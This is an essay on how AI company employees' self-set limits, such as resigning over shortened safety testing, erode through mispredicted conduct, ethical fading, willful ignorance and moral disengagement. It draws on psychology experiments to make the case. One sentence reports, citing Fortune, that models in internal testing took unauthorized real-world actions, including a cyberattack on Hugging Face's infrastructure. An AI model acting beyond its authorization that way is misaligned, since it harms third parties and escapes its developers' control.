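# How personal ethical limits erode among staff at AI developers

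## What a personal tripwire is and how it can fail

Some people who work at companies building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe that the technology could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction. Fortune (2026) reported that growing concern inside the leading companies led to a letter in July 2026 from more than 1,300 of their employees. Some employees who fear such harm took their jobs to lower the risk. They also know that their employer could change and that the job could change them, so a few decide in advance what would make them object, refuse a task or resign. One employee of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote down several such conditions before joining.

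*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), an 80,000 Hours career guide for people who want to reduce the risks of AI, advises anyone who takes such a job to stay ready to quit by keeping money, friends and intellectual influences outside the company and by repeatedly asking whether they could still leave. But being ready to quit helps little if a person doesn't recognize when to do it. It is an open question whether a limit that someone sets before starting the job still works after several years inside the organization.

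### The parts of a tripwire

A personal tripwire is a condition a person sets in advance that, if met, commits them to a stated action such as objecting, refusing or resigning. Companies have used the same idea for their models. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, described promises of the form "if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place", and called X a "tripwire capability". In Karnofsky's main example, X is the ability to coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon, and a developer without adequate protections should not deploy or even store such a model. A company can have different people draft, test and enforce such a promise, whereas an employee with a personal tripwire does all three, usually alone.

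Suppose a researcher resolves, "I will resign if the company releases a major model without the six weeks of outside safety testing it has publicly promised." The trigger is a release of that kind. The observation occurs when the researcher learns that the outside testers had only four weeks. The judgement is that four weeks is a breach, even though the testers had spent two weeks with an earlier version of the model. The action is resignation.

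This is a hard line, meaning that outsiders could verify the event that triggers it. A journalist, for example, could ask the testers how long they had. The same researcher might also resolve to resign "if I come to believe that management no longer takes safety seriously". That is a soft line, because the trigger is the researcher's own later judgement.

Hard lines are easier to check, but they are stand-ins for what the person cares about. For example, the company could allow the full six weeks and then ignore everything the testers found. A soft line covers cases that nobody foresaw, but the person has to judge whether it has been crossed, and their views may have drifted by then. Karnofsky discusses a similar difficulty in testing models. The ideal experiment would have amateurs try to build a weapon with a model's help. Since that is out of the question, developers give models easier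 and quicker tasks, and they can leave a buffer by acting when the results suggest that the dangerous capability is near. An employee could likewise draw a hard line some way short of the conduct they fear.

### What staff can see and change

Most triggers will involve a safety-relevant decision, meaning a choice at an AI developer that affects the risk of serious harm. Companies make such decisions when they release a model, shorten a test, rewrite a safety policy, agree on what a military customer may do, or decide how much to disclose about an incident. How much of this an employee can see and change depends heavily on rank.

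Senior executives largely decide when models are released. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A researcher can supply test results relevant to such a decision and argue about what they mean. A manager typically sees more of the schedule and can ask for another week, but has to persuade someone more senior to grant it.

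Researchers can see the most when a decision concerns tests they run themselves. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and had run some tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The people running the tests could have known this at the time, but colleagues elsewhere in the company would have had to rely on an internal report or the review itself. Security measures can further limit what employees can see. That same month, Anthropic described plans for several clearance levels and role-specific permissions to control who could access sensitive material such as training techniques. There are good reasons to guard against theft, but these controls also mean that fewer employees can notice a problem outside their own area.

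Contracts are even harder for staff below the leadership to see. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is a research scientist's account of trying to influence Google's dealings with the US government. Turner first objected to the company's sales to the Department of Homeland Security and approached Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge never to support autonomous weapons. Dean suggested writing to the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, but none of them replied. Turner then learned from press reports that Google was close to a deal with the Pentagon, and drafted a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, passed it to senior policy staff, but by Turner's account nobody took it up before Google signed. Turner concedes that readers cannot verify the private conversations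 the essay reports. Turner was unusually persistent and reached very senior people, so most researchers would probably have less influence.

When something goes wrong in a test, the people closest to it may find out before any executive does, which is the reverse of the usual order. Fortune reported that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorized actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Executives still largely decide what the public hears about such incidents.

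Staff often tie their personal limits to company safety policies. A line such as "I will resign if the company breaks its safety policy" can seem firm because the policy is a definite text that colleagues have also read, but the company can amend that text. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards its models need as their capabilities grow, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, was the ninth version and the fifth of that year. Some revisions only clarified the wording, while Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite". After running tests three days late in 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, on the ground that hurried tests are worse tests. This change crossed the line of any employee whose limit was "the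 company tests every three months". If an employee's limit was instead "the company follows its policy", the three-day delay was a breach, but the amended policy now allowed six months between tests.

### The chain from trigger to action

Assume that the trigger has in fact occurred. The person must notice it, judge that it crosses the line, and act. The chance that the tripwire works is then:

P(works) = P(notice) × P(judge it crossed, given notice) × P(act, given that judgement)

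The second and third terms are conditional on the stage before, so the formula does not require the stages to be independent.

The losses at each stage compound, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a person has a 70% chance of noticing, a 60% chance of then judging that the line has been crossed, and a 50% chance of acting on that judgement, they will act only about one time in five (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21), even though each step is at least as likely as not. With a 90% chance at every stage, the result is 0.73, so even a very reliable person would fail more than a quarter of the time.

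The chance that a tripwire works can't exceed the lowest of the three probabilities. If someone is certain to notice and certain to judge correctly, but has only a 50% chance of acting, their tripwire works half the time. Improving the weakest stage therefore helps most. Raising the chance of acting to 0.9 increases the overall chance of success from 0.21 to 0.38, while raising the chance of noticing to 0.9 increases it to only 0.27. A single pressure can also affect all three stages. An employee with a large shareholding might look less closely, interpret the limit more loosely and hesitate longer before acting. If that cut each probability by a fifth, the chance of success would fall from 0.21 to about 0.11.

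A person can fail to notice that they have reached a tripwire because the decision came to them as a scheduling question and they never thought of it as an ethical one. They can notice the tripwire but wrongly judge that they haven't crossed it, either because their sense of what is normal has shifted or because they have reinterpreted its wording to suit themselves. Or they can know they have crossed it and do nothing. Each later section covers one stage of the chain or one pressure on it.

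The formula leaves out false alarms, such as when someone with a badly set tripwire resigns over a rumor that turns out to be untrue. It also fits soft lines less well. Evidence that management has stopped caring about safety tends to arrive in small pieces over months, and no single piece forces a person to decide, so noticing and judging become hard to separate.

### Erosion and considered revision

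A person can drop a limit without the limit having failed, because some of what people learn inside a company ought to change their minds. Considered revision means changing a limit because of evidence or arguments that the person would have accepted when setting it. Erosion is the weakening of a limit through pressure, habit or self-interest that the person would not have endorsed at that time. 80,000 Hours makes much the same distinction. Some of the people it consulted warned against AI company jobs because colleagues can change a person's mind for reasons the person would not endorse. It adds that colleagues may also have good arguments that could improve the newcomer's beliefs.

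The researcher with the six-week line might decide three years later that four weeks is enough. Perhaps the testers now have tools that do the old six weeks' work in half the time, which would make the change a considered revision. Or perhaps the last two releases also had four weeks of testing, nothing went wrong, and an objection now would spoil a launch that friends have worked on for a year. Both sets of facts can be true at once, and if asked for a reason, the researcher will sincerely mention the tools.

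The definitions depend on what an earlier self would have accepted, but only the later self can judge that. The later self also knows more, which can be a good reason for moving the line or an excuse for it. And the arguments a person hears at work are not a fair sample. 80,000 Hours expects most employees to be honest about the merits of their company's work, but points out that companies select them for their belief in its decisions. A researcher might hear ten sound arguments for shorter tests and none against, because the doubters left or never applied. The researcher's earlier self would have accepted each argument but would also have wanted to hear the other side, so it seems fairer to call this erosion.

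Refusing every revision to a personal limit would not solve the problem, because people usually set their first limits when they know least about how the company works. Someone who resigns over a harmless technicality also gives up whatever good they were doing there.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Psychologists have run experiments on several of the failures described above. An experiment can isolate a cause, but it usually involves strangers doing an artificial task for about an hour with little at stake. Studies of other organizations follow real decisions over years. Many of them begin after a disaster, when the investigator already knows which small compromise mattered. Public statements by AI staff concern the right people and companies, but they come from those who chose to speak, and an employee who quietly let a limit go and stayed has little reason to publish anything. Mrinank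 Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote on leaving in 2026 of having seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Sharma did not give a specific reason for leaving.

No published study appears to have recorded the tripwires of AI staff and followed them over time. Fortune cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe. But believing there is a risk doesn't commit anyone to act on it. The closest thing to a study of limits is an anonymous survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, developed with Coventry University. It is open to staff at six leading developers and covers the concerns they could raise,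 the barriers to speaking up and the channels for doing so. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to be public yet. The results would show responses at only one point in time, because anonymity makes it hard to match a person's answers with those they give two years later.

Others have made proposals that would produce some of the missing data. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, from May 2026, is a plan to ask lab employees whether they would sign a conditional pledge, a promise to act that takes effect only once a stated number of others have signed. The blogger lovkush describes suggesting to an Anthropic researcher at a house party that lab staff publish their red lines. The researcher replied that people would copy and paste a standard statement and treat it as a checkbox exercise. lovkush then proposed that staff post a short note every six months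 confirming that they had reflected on the risks and benefits of their work and decided whether to stay, but admits that the same objection applies. Still, if even a few dozen people wrote these notes in their own words and included their current limits, someone could compare each person's first and sixth notes to see what had changed.

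## How well people predict their own conduct

Anyone who decides in advance to resign under certain conditions is predicting their own behavior, often years ahead and in a situation they have never faced. Psychologists test such predictions by describing an ethically awkward situation to one group, asking what they would do, and putting another group in that situation. In most of the experiments described here, people behaved worse than predicted, usually by a wide margin, but in experiments on cheating they behaved better.

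### An unethical request from someone in charge

In 2012 Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange tested how students at a Dutch university would respond to an unethical request. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023), a review of ways to study whistleblowing, describes the setup. An experimenter told each student about a pilot study of sensory deprivation that had caused panic and hallucinations, then asked the student to recommend the study to other students as "exciting" and "incredible" without mentioning these effects. A student who objected could refuse or report him by filling in an ethics committee's form and dropping it in a mailbox in the room.

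Of 149 students, 77% did as he asked, 14% refused and 9% reported him. When the researchers asked 138 other students what they would do in that position, only 4% expected to obey, and most expected to report him.

In *On the dynamics of disobedience*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) reported a larger version with 600 students in Palermo. Here the experimenter admitted stopping some earlier participants from leaving when they asked to, and said his career mattered more to him than another person's safety. After asking for the message, he left each student alone for two minutes to think, then returned and invited them to type it. The researchers randomly assigned 100 students to each of six situations and recorded only whether they complied or refused.

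| Situation | Share who refused |
|---|---|
| Student read a description and predicted their own response | 86% |
| Student faced the experimenter alone | 21% |
| Experimenter mentioned that the previous student had refused | 26% |
| Student had just refused a professor's request to give false testimony | 42% |
| Experimenter also wanted the student to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Student sat with two others, secretly actors, who refused aloud | 76% |

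Random assignment makes the gap between 86% and 21% a cleaner result than the one from 2012, which used a separate sample of forecasters. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo still advise caution. The question "What would you do?" may have hinted to forecasters that something was wrong, and some students in the laboratory may have thought they were helping a pleasant researcher with his work. In the chain from trigger to action, the 21% reflects noticing, judging and acting together. A forecaster reads a detailed description with no experimenter in the room, so the unfairness of the request is easy to notice. A future breach is similarly easy to notice for an employee who imagines it at home while writing down a limit.

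Some refusals had little to do with ethics. One student who faced the extra meetings thought the research was valuable and refused only to avoid the meetings. Two students who sat beside the actors said they would have written the message if the others had agreed to.

People who set a tripwire may differ from these students, but character made only a modest difference in these studies. In the 2012 experiment, those who obeyed, refused and reported did not differ significantly in personality. In Palermo, students with less authoritarian attitudes refused more often, but the effect was small compared with that of two refusing peers. By the study's estimates, scoring ten points lower on its authoritarianism scale, about one standard deviation, would raise a lone student's chance of refusing from roughly 21% to 28%.

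### What people expect to feel

People lose very little by refusing a stranger's request for a message. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) studied a situation in which people had more to lose, because they wanted something from the person mistreating them. They asked 197 women to imagine an interview for a research assistant job in which a man asked whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable and whether women should wear bras to work. Of the women, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question, and 28% said they would leave or confront him rudely.

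The researchers then advertised such a job and interviewed 50 women who thought it was real. The interviewer asked half of them the harassing questions. All 25 answered every question, and nobody left or reported him. About a third politely asked why he wanted to know, but most waited until the end, when he invited questions. With only 25 women, the true refusal rate could plausibly be as high as about one in eight, which is still far below 68%.

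The women who imagined the interview also expected more anger and less fear than the interviewed women reported. Of those who imagined it, 27% expected anger and 2% expected fear, while 16% of those who went through it reported anger and 40% reported some fear. The comparison is rough, because the interviewees rated a list of moods while the forecasters described their likely reactions. But within the real interviews, the more afraid a woman was, the less likely she was to confront the man (a correlation of −0.40), while anger had almost no relationship with confronting him. The forecasters had therefore based their predictions on anger, which did little to produce confrontation.

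In another experiment, the emotion people predicted barely appeared. *People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes a study by Kerry Kawakami and colleagues with 120 volunteers, none of them black. Half sat in a waiting room with two actors, one black and one white. The black actor bumped the white actor's knee on the way out, and the white actor then either said nothing, made a racist remark or used an extreme slur. Afterwards, each volunteer who had been in the room chose one of the two actors as a partner for a task. The other volunteers only heard about the scene and predicted how they would react.

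Between 10% and 20% of the forecasters said they would choose the white actor, but 63% of the volunteers in the room did. Volunteers who heard a racist comment were no more upset than those who heard nothing. Forecasters did no better when Kawakami's team showed them a video shot from the volunteer's point of view. Of those who watched it, 17% expected to choose the white actor, but 73% of volunteers did so in person. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, suggested in York University's *Study finds reactions to racism not as strong as we think* that people may limit their distress by treating such a remark as a joke.

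This matters especially for soft lines. An employee who plans to resign "if the company does something that appalls me" is relying on a feeling to recognize when the line has been crossed. If the feeling is weaker than expected, or the employee feels afraid instead, the line may never seem to have been crossed. With a hard line, such as a missed testing period, the employee can recognize the crossing without feeling outraged, but may still need some strong feeling to act on it.

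### Why the forecasts fail

Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues explain the pattern as a conflict between a "should" self, concerned with principles and long-term interests, and a "want" self, concerned with what is attractive or comfortable now. The "should" self dominates when people predict their behavior, because nothing is yet at stake, and the "want" self takes over when they have to act. A researcher thinking about a shortened test next year considers what a responsible person would do, but when the meeting comes, the researcher wants to avoid a quarrel and keep the manager's goodwill.

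In the third part of the account, which concerns memory, people look back in terms of "should" again and believe they behaved more ethically than they did. This keeps them from learning from their failed predictions. A researcher who let a minor breach pass last spring but remembers having "raised concerns" will set the next limit just as confidently. Prentice (2013), in *Teaching Behavioral Ethics*, organizes advice for students around the same stages and recommends taking the "want" self into account when predicting.

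The interview study fits this account, but its forecasts were far too bold even though Woodzicka and LaFrance explicitly told forecasters to write how they would react, not how they should. Either people cannot separate the two questions, or they honestly described what they would do if angry but were wrong to expect anger. The second explanation requires no conflict between selves. Fear can also keep people quiet when they want to speak. In an earlier study of women's responses to sexist remarks, which Woodzicka and LaFrance cite, 45% of the women who thought of a confrontational reply said nothing aloud.

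Another possibility is that some forecasters knew their answer was wrong but gave it because it made them look good. Fischer and Gollwitzer consider this a serious weakness of studies based on imagined scenarios, since people can claim they would report wrongdoing without risking anything. It seems less of a problem for a limit that someone writes down privately, although people also like to think well of themselves.

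Eliot Smith and Diane Mackie offered a more forgiving reading of Kawakami's experiment, which the Yale Daily News reported. They suggested that people's emotions depend on the role they have in mind, and that those who read about or watched the incident were thinking of themselves as egalitarians. By the same logic, an employee may think of themselves as a person worried about AI risk when they set a limit, but as a member of a team with a launch date when a situation tests it.

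### When people behave better than they predicted

Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, gave students 15 tedious arithmetic problems and offered $5 for getting at least ten right. The researchers told the students that a software fault would reveal the answer to any problem if they pressed the space bar, and led them to believe nobody could tell whether they had pressed it. Other students saw the same problems and predicted for each one whether they would look at the answer. They expected to cheat on 4.82 problems on average, but the students who took the test cheated on 0.96.

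Sensors on the students' bodies recorded more arousal in those who could actually cheat than in those who only imagined it, and students with higher arousal on two of the three measures cheated less. The researchers concluded that people fail to predict how strongly they will feel. The interview study suggests the same, though in this case the unexpected emotion favored honesty. The main comparison involved only 39 people, but a larger pilot study found the same gap, as did the group's later paper, *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts*.

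In a follow-up article for trial lawyers, *Why we might be more moral than we think* (2012), the same researchers pointed out that their students had to do something to cheat but could stay honest by doing nothing. They thought people would probably overestimate themselves when behaving well requires action, because intense arousal can make a person freeze. They also thought a $100 prize might have reversed their result.

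The difference between action and inaction doesn't explain everything. In Palermo, the students who complied had to sit down and type a dishonest message, which takes more effort than leaving. Social pressure may matter more. A student could solve the arithmetic problems honestly without offending anyone, but refusing the experimenter meant defying him to his face.

If that is right, how well people predict their own conduct depends on the type of limit. When nobody is pressing for a particular answer, "I will not falsify a test result" resembles the arithmetic test, and people may keep such a limit more reliably than they expect. "I will object in the launch meeting" and "I will resign" both require someone to act against the wishes of people they know, so those predictions deserve less trust.

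### The gap between intending and doing

An intention is not quite the same as a forecast, since a person can intend to do something while doubting that they will. Research on intentions covers far more ordinary behavior, much of it related to health. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions compared with a control group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior changed by 0.36, a little over half as much.

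There is much less evidence on whistleblowing. Fischer and Gollwitzer compared a small selection of studies, two each using written scenarios, staged situations and games played for money. More than 60% of participants said they would report wrongdoing in the scenarios, but fewer than 40% reported it in the staged situations or games. The wrongdoing and what participants stood to lose by reporting it varied between studies, so the difference doesn't isolate the gap between what people say they would do and what they do. Fischer and Gollwitzer also cite a 2005 meta-analysis in which the factors that predicted an intention to report did not always predict actual reporting. Each of its results on actual behavior came from only two to six studies.

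### How far this applies to AI staff

Employees of an AI developer may have more time to respond than the students, who met the problem without warning and had only minutes. A researcher who learns that a test will be cut short may have weeks to check the facts, talk to friends and draft an objection. Fischer and Gollwitzer assume that people usually plan whistleblowing in advance. If so, their intentions should predict their conduct better than in a sudden confrontation. But extra time also makes it easier to put things off. The women in the job interview postponed even a polite question until the end, and an employee with no deadline can postpone an objection until after the launch.

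AI researchers have more to lose by refusing than the students in Palermo did. The experimenter had already paid each student €4 and promised that they could keep it if they withdrew. The students had no career to protect and would probably never work with him, yet 79% complied when alone. An AI researcher may be risking a salary, shares and friendships, and will have to face the same manager the next day.

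Colleagues could make it easier or harder to keep a limit. The rate of refusal more than tripled when two other people in the same room refused, but hearing about an earlier refusal made no statistically significant difference. Reading a former colleague's resignation letter may be more like hearing about an earlier refusal. However, the students learned only that some strangers had refused, and a letter from a respected friend would presumably have more influence. Someone who sets a limit before joining cannot know which colleagues will be present when it is tested.

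None of these experiments tested a tripwire directly. The people who made the predictions were not the ones who had to act, so the results compare average predictions with average behavior. They don't show whether someone who makes a definite commitment keeps it. Making a commitment could change what a person does, especially if it is an if-then plan. The students who had just refused the professor then refused the experimenter twice as often as those who hadn't, perhaps because they wanted to be consistent. Whistleblowing research also lacks studies that follow people over time. Fischer and Gollwitzer knew of none that had measured people before anyone knew who would speak up.

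A new employee who feels 95% sure of resigning over a broken promise is probably overestimating the chance, though no experiment has yet measured by how much. Knowing about the research may not be enough to correct the estimate. According to W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority*, most people who learn how many participants gave severe electric shocks in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments still believe that they would have stopped.

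## Ethical fading: when a decision stops looking like an ethical one

Even an employee who would act on an ethical limit can fail to notice that they have reached it. One reason is ethical fading, in which a person stops seeing the ethical side of a decision and treats it as a business or technical matter. This can happen without any change in the person's values. For example, someone who still firmly believes that no company should release a dangerous model may be thinking about server capacity during the meeting where their company decides to release one.

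In *Ethical Fading*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) traced the process to self-deception, in which people act in their own interest while falsely believing they have kept to their principles. They named four things that make self-deception easier: euphemism, the slippery slope, errors about who caused what, and the limits of a person's own viewpoint. They argued that ethics training has little effect because it ignores all four.

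### How the ethical side drops out

Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical Fading* gives "greased the wheels" as a euphemism for paying a bribe. At an AI developer, "we're accepting some residual bio risk" is easier to say than "this model might help someone make a virus, and we're releasing it anyway". Technical language isn't always a euphemism, though. "It failed 4 of 50 refusal tests" gives a colleague more information than "it's dangerous". A reasonable check is whether the speaker can still say in ordinary words whom the decision might hurt.

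People on a slippery slope grow numb to something as it recurs. National Affairs' *More wrong* summarizes an experiment that measured similar numbing outside the laboratory. Researchers texted 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, the participants rated these cases as less unethical than cases they had not seen. They were judging strangers' conduct rather than their own, but a safety researcher who reads alarming model outputs every day probably gets much more repetition than they did. A group's idea of acceptable risk can also shift, through a separate process.

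People also misjudge who caused what. *Always the hero to ourselves* (Moore, 2016) describes evidence that people tend to credit themselves with actions that have pleasant associations and attribute unpleasant ones to somebody else. In one study, how participants felt about themselves at the time influenced whether they thought a voice they heard was their own. Such errors are easy to make about a model release because so many people contribute to it. The testers may think the executives decide, while the executives may assume the testers would have objected if anything were wrong.

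People see their own interests most clearly. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, cite research in which people negotiating over scarce resources took more than others thought they deserved, without realizing it. They also cite a study in which negotiators misrepresented information more often when they could win $100 than when they could win $1. Rees and colleagues suggest that the larger prize made people focus on themselves, so the ethical side of the decision faded. Other researchers attribute the same result to simple calculation, and it fits both explanations. In a launch meeting, everyone can picture how a delay would affect the team more easily than how the model might harm strangers.

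### A fine that reduced cooperation

Five years before they described ethical fading, the same two researchers tested whether a small penalty could change what kind of decision people thought they were making. *Stumbling into bad behavior*, a newspaper article by Bazerman and Tenbrunsel reposted on the site Almendron, describes the experiment. Participants had to decide whether to keep to an agreement. The researchers told some of them that they would face a modest fine for breaking it and told others that there was no penalty. The participants who faced the fine cheated more, although an economist would expect a fine to increase compliance because it makes cheating less profitable.

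Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, found in two studies that people cooperated less under a weak penalty than under no penalty. The second study suggested that the penalty led people to see a business decision rather than an ethical one, so they asked whether breaking the agreement was worth the fine instead of whether it was right.

An AI developer could produce the same effect by accident. Suppose a team that skips a safety test has to fill in a form and loses two days. A manager might start to decide whether to skip the test by weighing the benefit against the two-day delay. A penalty that outweighed the benefit could still make people comply, even if they saw only a business decision. The experiment may also overstate the danger for some staff. A safety researcher who helped write the testing rule might still see it as an ethical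 matter, whatever the penalty.

Even the name of a task can affect behavior. Rees and colleagues describe experiments in which people were less generous in a game called "Wall Street" than in a "community" game with identical payoffs. But the players may have taken the name as a clue to how others would behave, so the result doesn't prove that they lost sight of the ethics.

### From a safety question to a launch date

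An invented example shows how fading could defeat a tripwire. A researcher has written down two limits. The soft line is "I will object in writing if we are about to release a model that I think is unsafe." The hard line is "I will object in writing if we are about to release a model before the outside testers have reported on biological weapons." The company wants to release a new model in a month and holds four weekly meetings about it. The last two columns of the table show whether the researcher would notice that the discussion is relevant to each limit.

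| Meeting | Question on the agenda | What people say about the tests | Soft line | Hard line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the model safe to release? | It sometimes helps with dangerous virology questions, so outside testers will investigate | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | What testing do we still need? | The outside testers need six weeks | Probably | Yes |
| 3 | Which open items block the launch? | "External bio eval" can finish after the launch | Probably not | Yes |
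| 4 | Tuesday or Thursday? | Nothing | No | Only if the researcher remembers to check |

At the first meeting, someone asks what a malicious user could do with the model. At the second, nobody disputes the concern, but most of the discussion is about the schedule. At the third, a product manager sorts 14 open items into two columns and puts the "external bio eval" under "after launch", between a translation bug and a billing fix, reasoning that the company can always add a filter later.

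The third meeting is the last at which the researcher would recognize a written tripwire without special effort. Nobody mentions safety, so to apply the soft line the researcher would have to stop and ask whether the model seems safe. The hard line names the outside testers' report, which is the item on the screen, so the researcher only has to notice the match. At the fourth meeting, marketing prefers Thursday because a competitor has an event on Tuesday. Nothing anyone says matches either line, and the researcher votes for Thursday.

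Nobody in these meetings lied or argued that the risk was acceptable. A colleague who joined at the fourth meeting would have had almost no chance of noticing a problem. The example favors the hard line, though, which would have been useless if the danger had been cyberattacks instead of weapons. Even at the fourth meeting, the researcher could have caught the problem with a limit tied to something discussed there, such as "when anyone proposes a launch date, I will check whether the testers have reported".

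### Choosing not to know

Before voting, the researcher could have sent the testers a one-line message. But people often pass up easily obtained information when the answer might oblige them to do something. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested this with a game in which one person chose between two options that each paid both them and an anonymous partner. Option A paid the chooser $6 and option B paid the chooser $5. In one version, the partner got $1 under A and $5 under B, so the chooser could give up $1 to get the partner $4 more. A second version swapped the partner's payments, which made A better for both.

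When choosers knew they were playing the first version, 74% picked the fair option, B. Other choosers did not know which version they had, but could find out at no cost by clicking a button. Among those playing the first version, only 37% picked B. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, suspected that some people had not bothered to click. They made everyone open one of two folders, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The share of fair choices still fell from 78% to 22%, although only 27 people made choices.

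*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the pattern on a larger scale by pooling experiments with 6,531 participants. Of these, 40% avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

The share of people who stay ignorant depends heavily on the situation. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that it ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, and that time pressure raises it. In one experiment, it fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to see the information, and fell further when they would see it unless they declined. So at an AI developer, it could matter a good deal whether everyone in a release meeting receives the test results or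 has to request them.

Medical Xpress (2023) reported that all the experiments in the meta-analysis took place online or in American and Western European laboratories. Participants usually made decisions about small sums of money. An AI employee who learns of a problem may feel obliged to confront their manager, which gives them a stronger reason not to ask than the participants had. But some employees are employed to find problems. And sometimes staff have no choice about what they know, as at Google, which has a limited view of how the Pentagon uses its AI.

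The wording of a question could matter too. In *Combatting willful ignorance*, Vu suggests that strongly moral language threatens people's self-image and so encourages them to avoid information, though she says this needs more testing. If she is right, "Have the testers reported?" would be a better question for a launch meeting than "Are we endangering the public?"

### Seeing the problem and explaining it away

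A person who avoids information presumably suspects that it will be unwelcome. One objection to the idea of ethical fading, then, is that people often see the ethical issue and persuade themselves to ignore it. One of Rees and colleagues' examples can be read this way. They attribute recommendations of Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment fund to fading, but a trader they quote knew that its steady returns were statistically impossible and recalled, "You'd stop yourself from wondering."

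The psychologist Albert Bandura called this kind of self-persuasion moral disengagement. In his theory, people usually avoid doing wrong because they expect to condemn themselves for it, and certain ways of thinking switch off that self-condemnation. *Why Employees Do Bad Things* (Moore, Detert and colleagues, 2012) lists eight of them. A person can tell themselves that the act serves a greater good, give it a milder name, or compare it with something worse. They can pass responsibility up to a boss or spread it across a group. They can play down the harm, treat the victims as less than human, or blame them for what happens. An AI employee might think that a rushed launch will pay for safety research, that a rival would release something worse, or that the decision belongs to the executives.

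Any of these thoughts could be true. A rival may really be more reckless, for example. Bandura's list describes the forms excuses take, but it can't be used to tell an excuse from a good reason. One test is whether the employee would accept the same argument from a company they distrust. Some outside critics believe AI staff will find a way to see almost anything their employer does as responsible, though this is an opinion rather than a measured finding. An employee can also think a decision was wrong and keep working there without inventing a justification.

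Moore and colleagues wrote an eight-item questionnaire to measure how readily people think in these ways. They gave it to 141 employees of various organizations in the southeastern United States, and asked each employee's supervisor and a coworker how often they had seen the employee do things such as falsify a receipt or leak confidential information. Questionnaire scores correlated at 0.47 with the supervisors' ratings and 0.52 with the coworkers', accounting for roughly a quarter of the variation in reported misconduct.

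In another of their studies, 18% of business students said they would send a client a fraudulent fax if a supervisor at a bank told them to. Each additional point on the questionnaire's seven-point scale roughly doubled the odds of that answer. Scores on a standard test of moral reasoning had almost no relationship with it, which suggests that skill at ethical argument may offer little protection.

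These studies treat moral disengagement as a stable trait, so they don't show that working at a company increases it. Insurance Journal's *How People Rationalize Bad Choices* (2019) describes experiments that come closer to showing erosion. The more people stood to gain, the more likely they were to use moral disengagement to break their own standards.

Employees should respond differently to a reminder depending on whether they have lost sight of an ethical issue or are explaining it away. Those who have lost sight of it should reconsider when someone asks, before the decision, whom it could harm. Those who are explaining it away have already thought about it and should answer with reasons for going ahead. A company could ask this question in a random half of its release reviews and see whether it led to more objections or only to longer justifications. Private notes from each meeting would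 also help, because people can invent an innocent account afterwards. Participants in the sanctions experiment who said they saw a business decision may have been making an excuse.

Existing experiments offer some support for both inattention and excuse-seeking as reasons people avoid information. Grossman and Hua cite studies in which people stayed ignorant even though it cost them money, which is hard to explain by inattention. Vu and colleagues compared people who asked for the information with people who received it without asking. ACSH's *Willful Ignorance* explains that the two groups should be equally altruistic if people who avoid information are merely inattentive, but that those who ask should be more altruistic if the avoiders are looking for an excuse. Vu and colleagues concluded that the evidence was consistent with excuse-seeking.

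However, Grossman and Hua think inattention and limited memory may explain a sizable share of ignorant choices. Rees and colleagues describe an experiment in which negotiators who faced a loss were more likely to lie than those who faced a gain, but only under time pressure. That looks more like an automatic reaction than a considered excuse.

Moral disengagement may also lead to ethical fading. Moore hypothesized in *Moral Disengagement in Processes of Organizational Corruption* that disengagement dulls people's awareness of the ethical content of their decisions. An employee who has argued at three launches that a late test report "doesn't block" the release may not even think about the report at the fourth. A reminder might be enough for that employee. Someone who still makes the excuse would also need a limit that rules it out, such as one stating that a report due after the launch counts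 as missing.

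## Normalization of deviance: when a group's idea of acceptable risk moves

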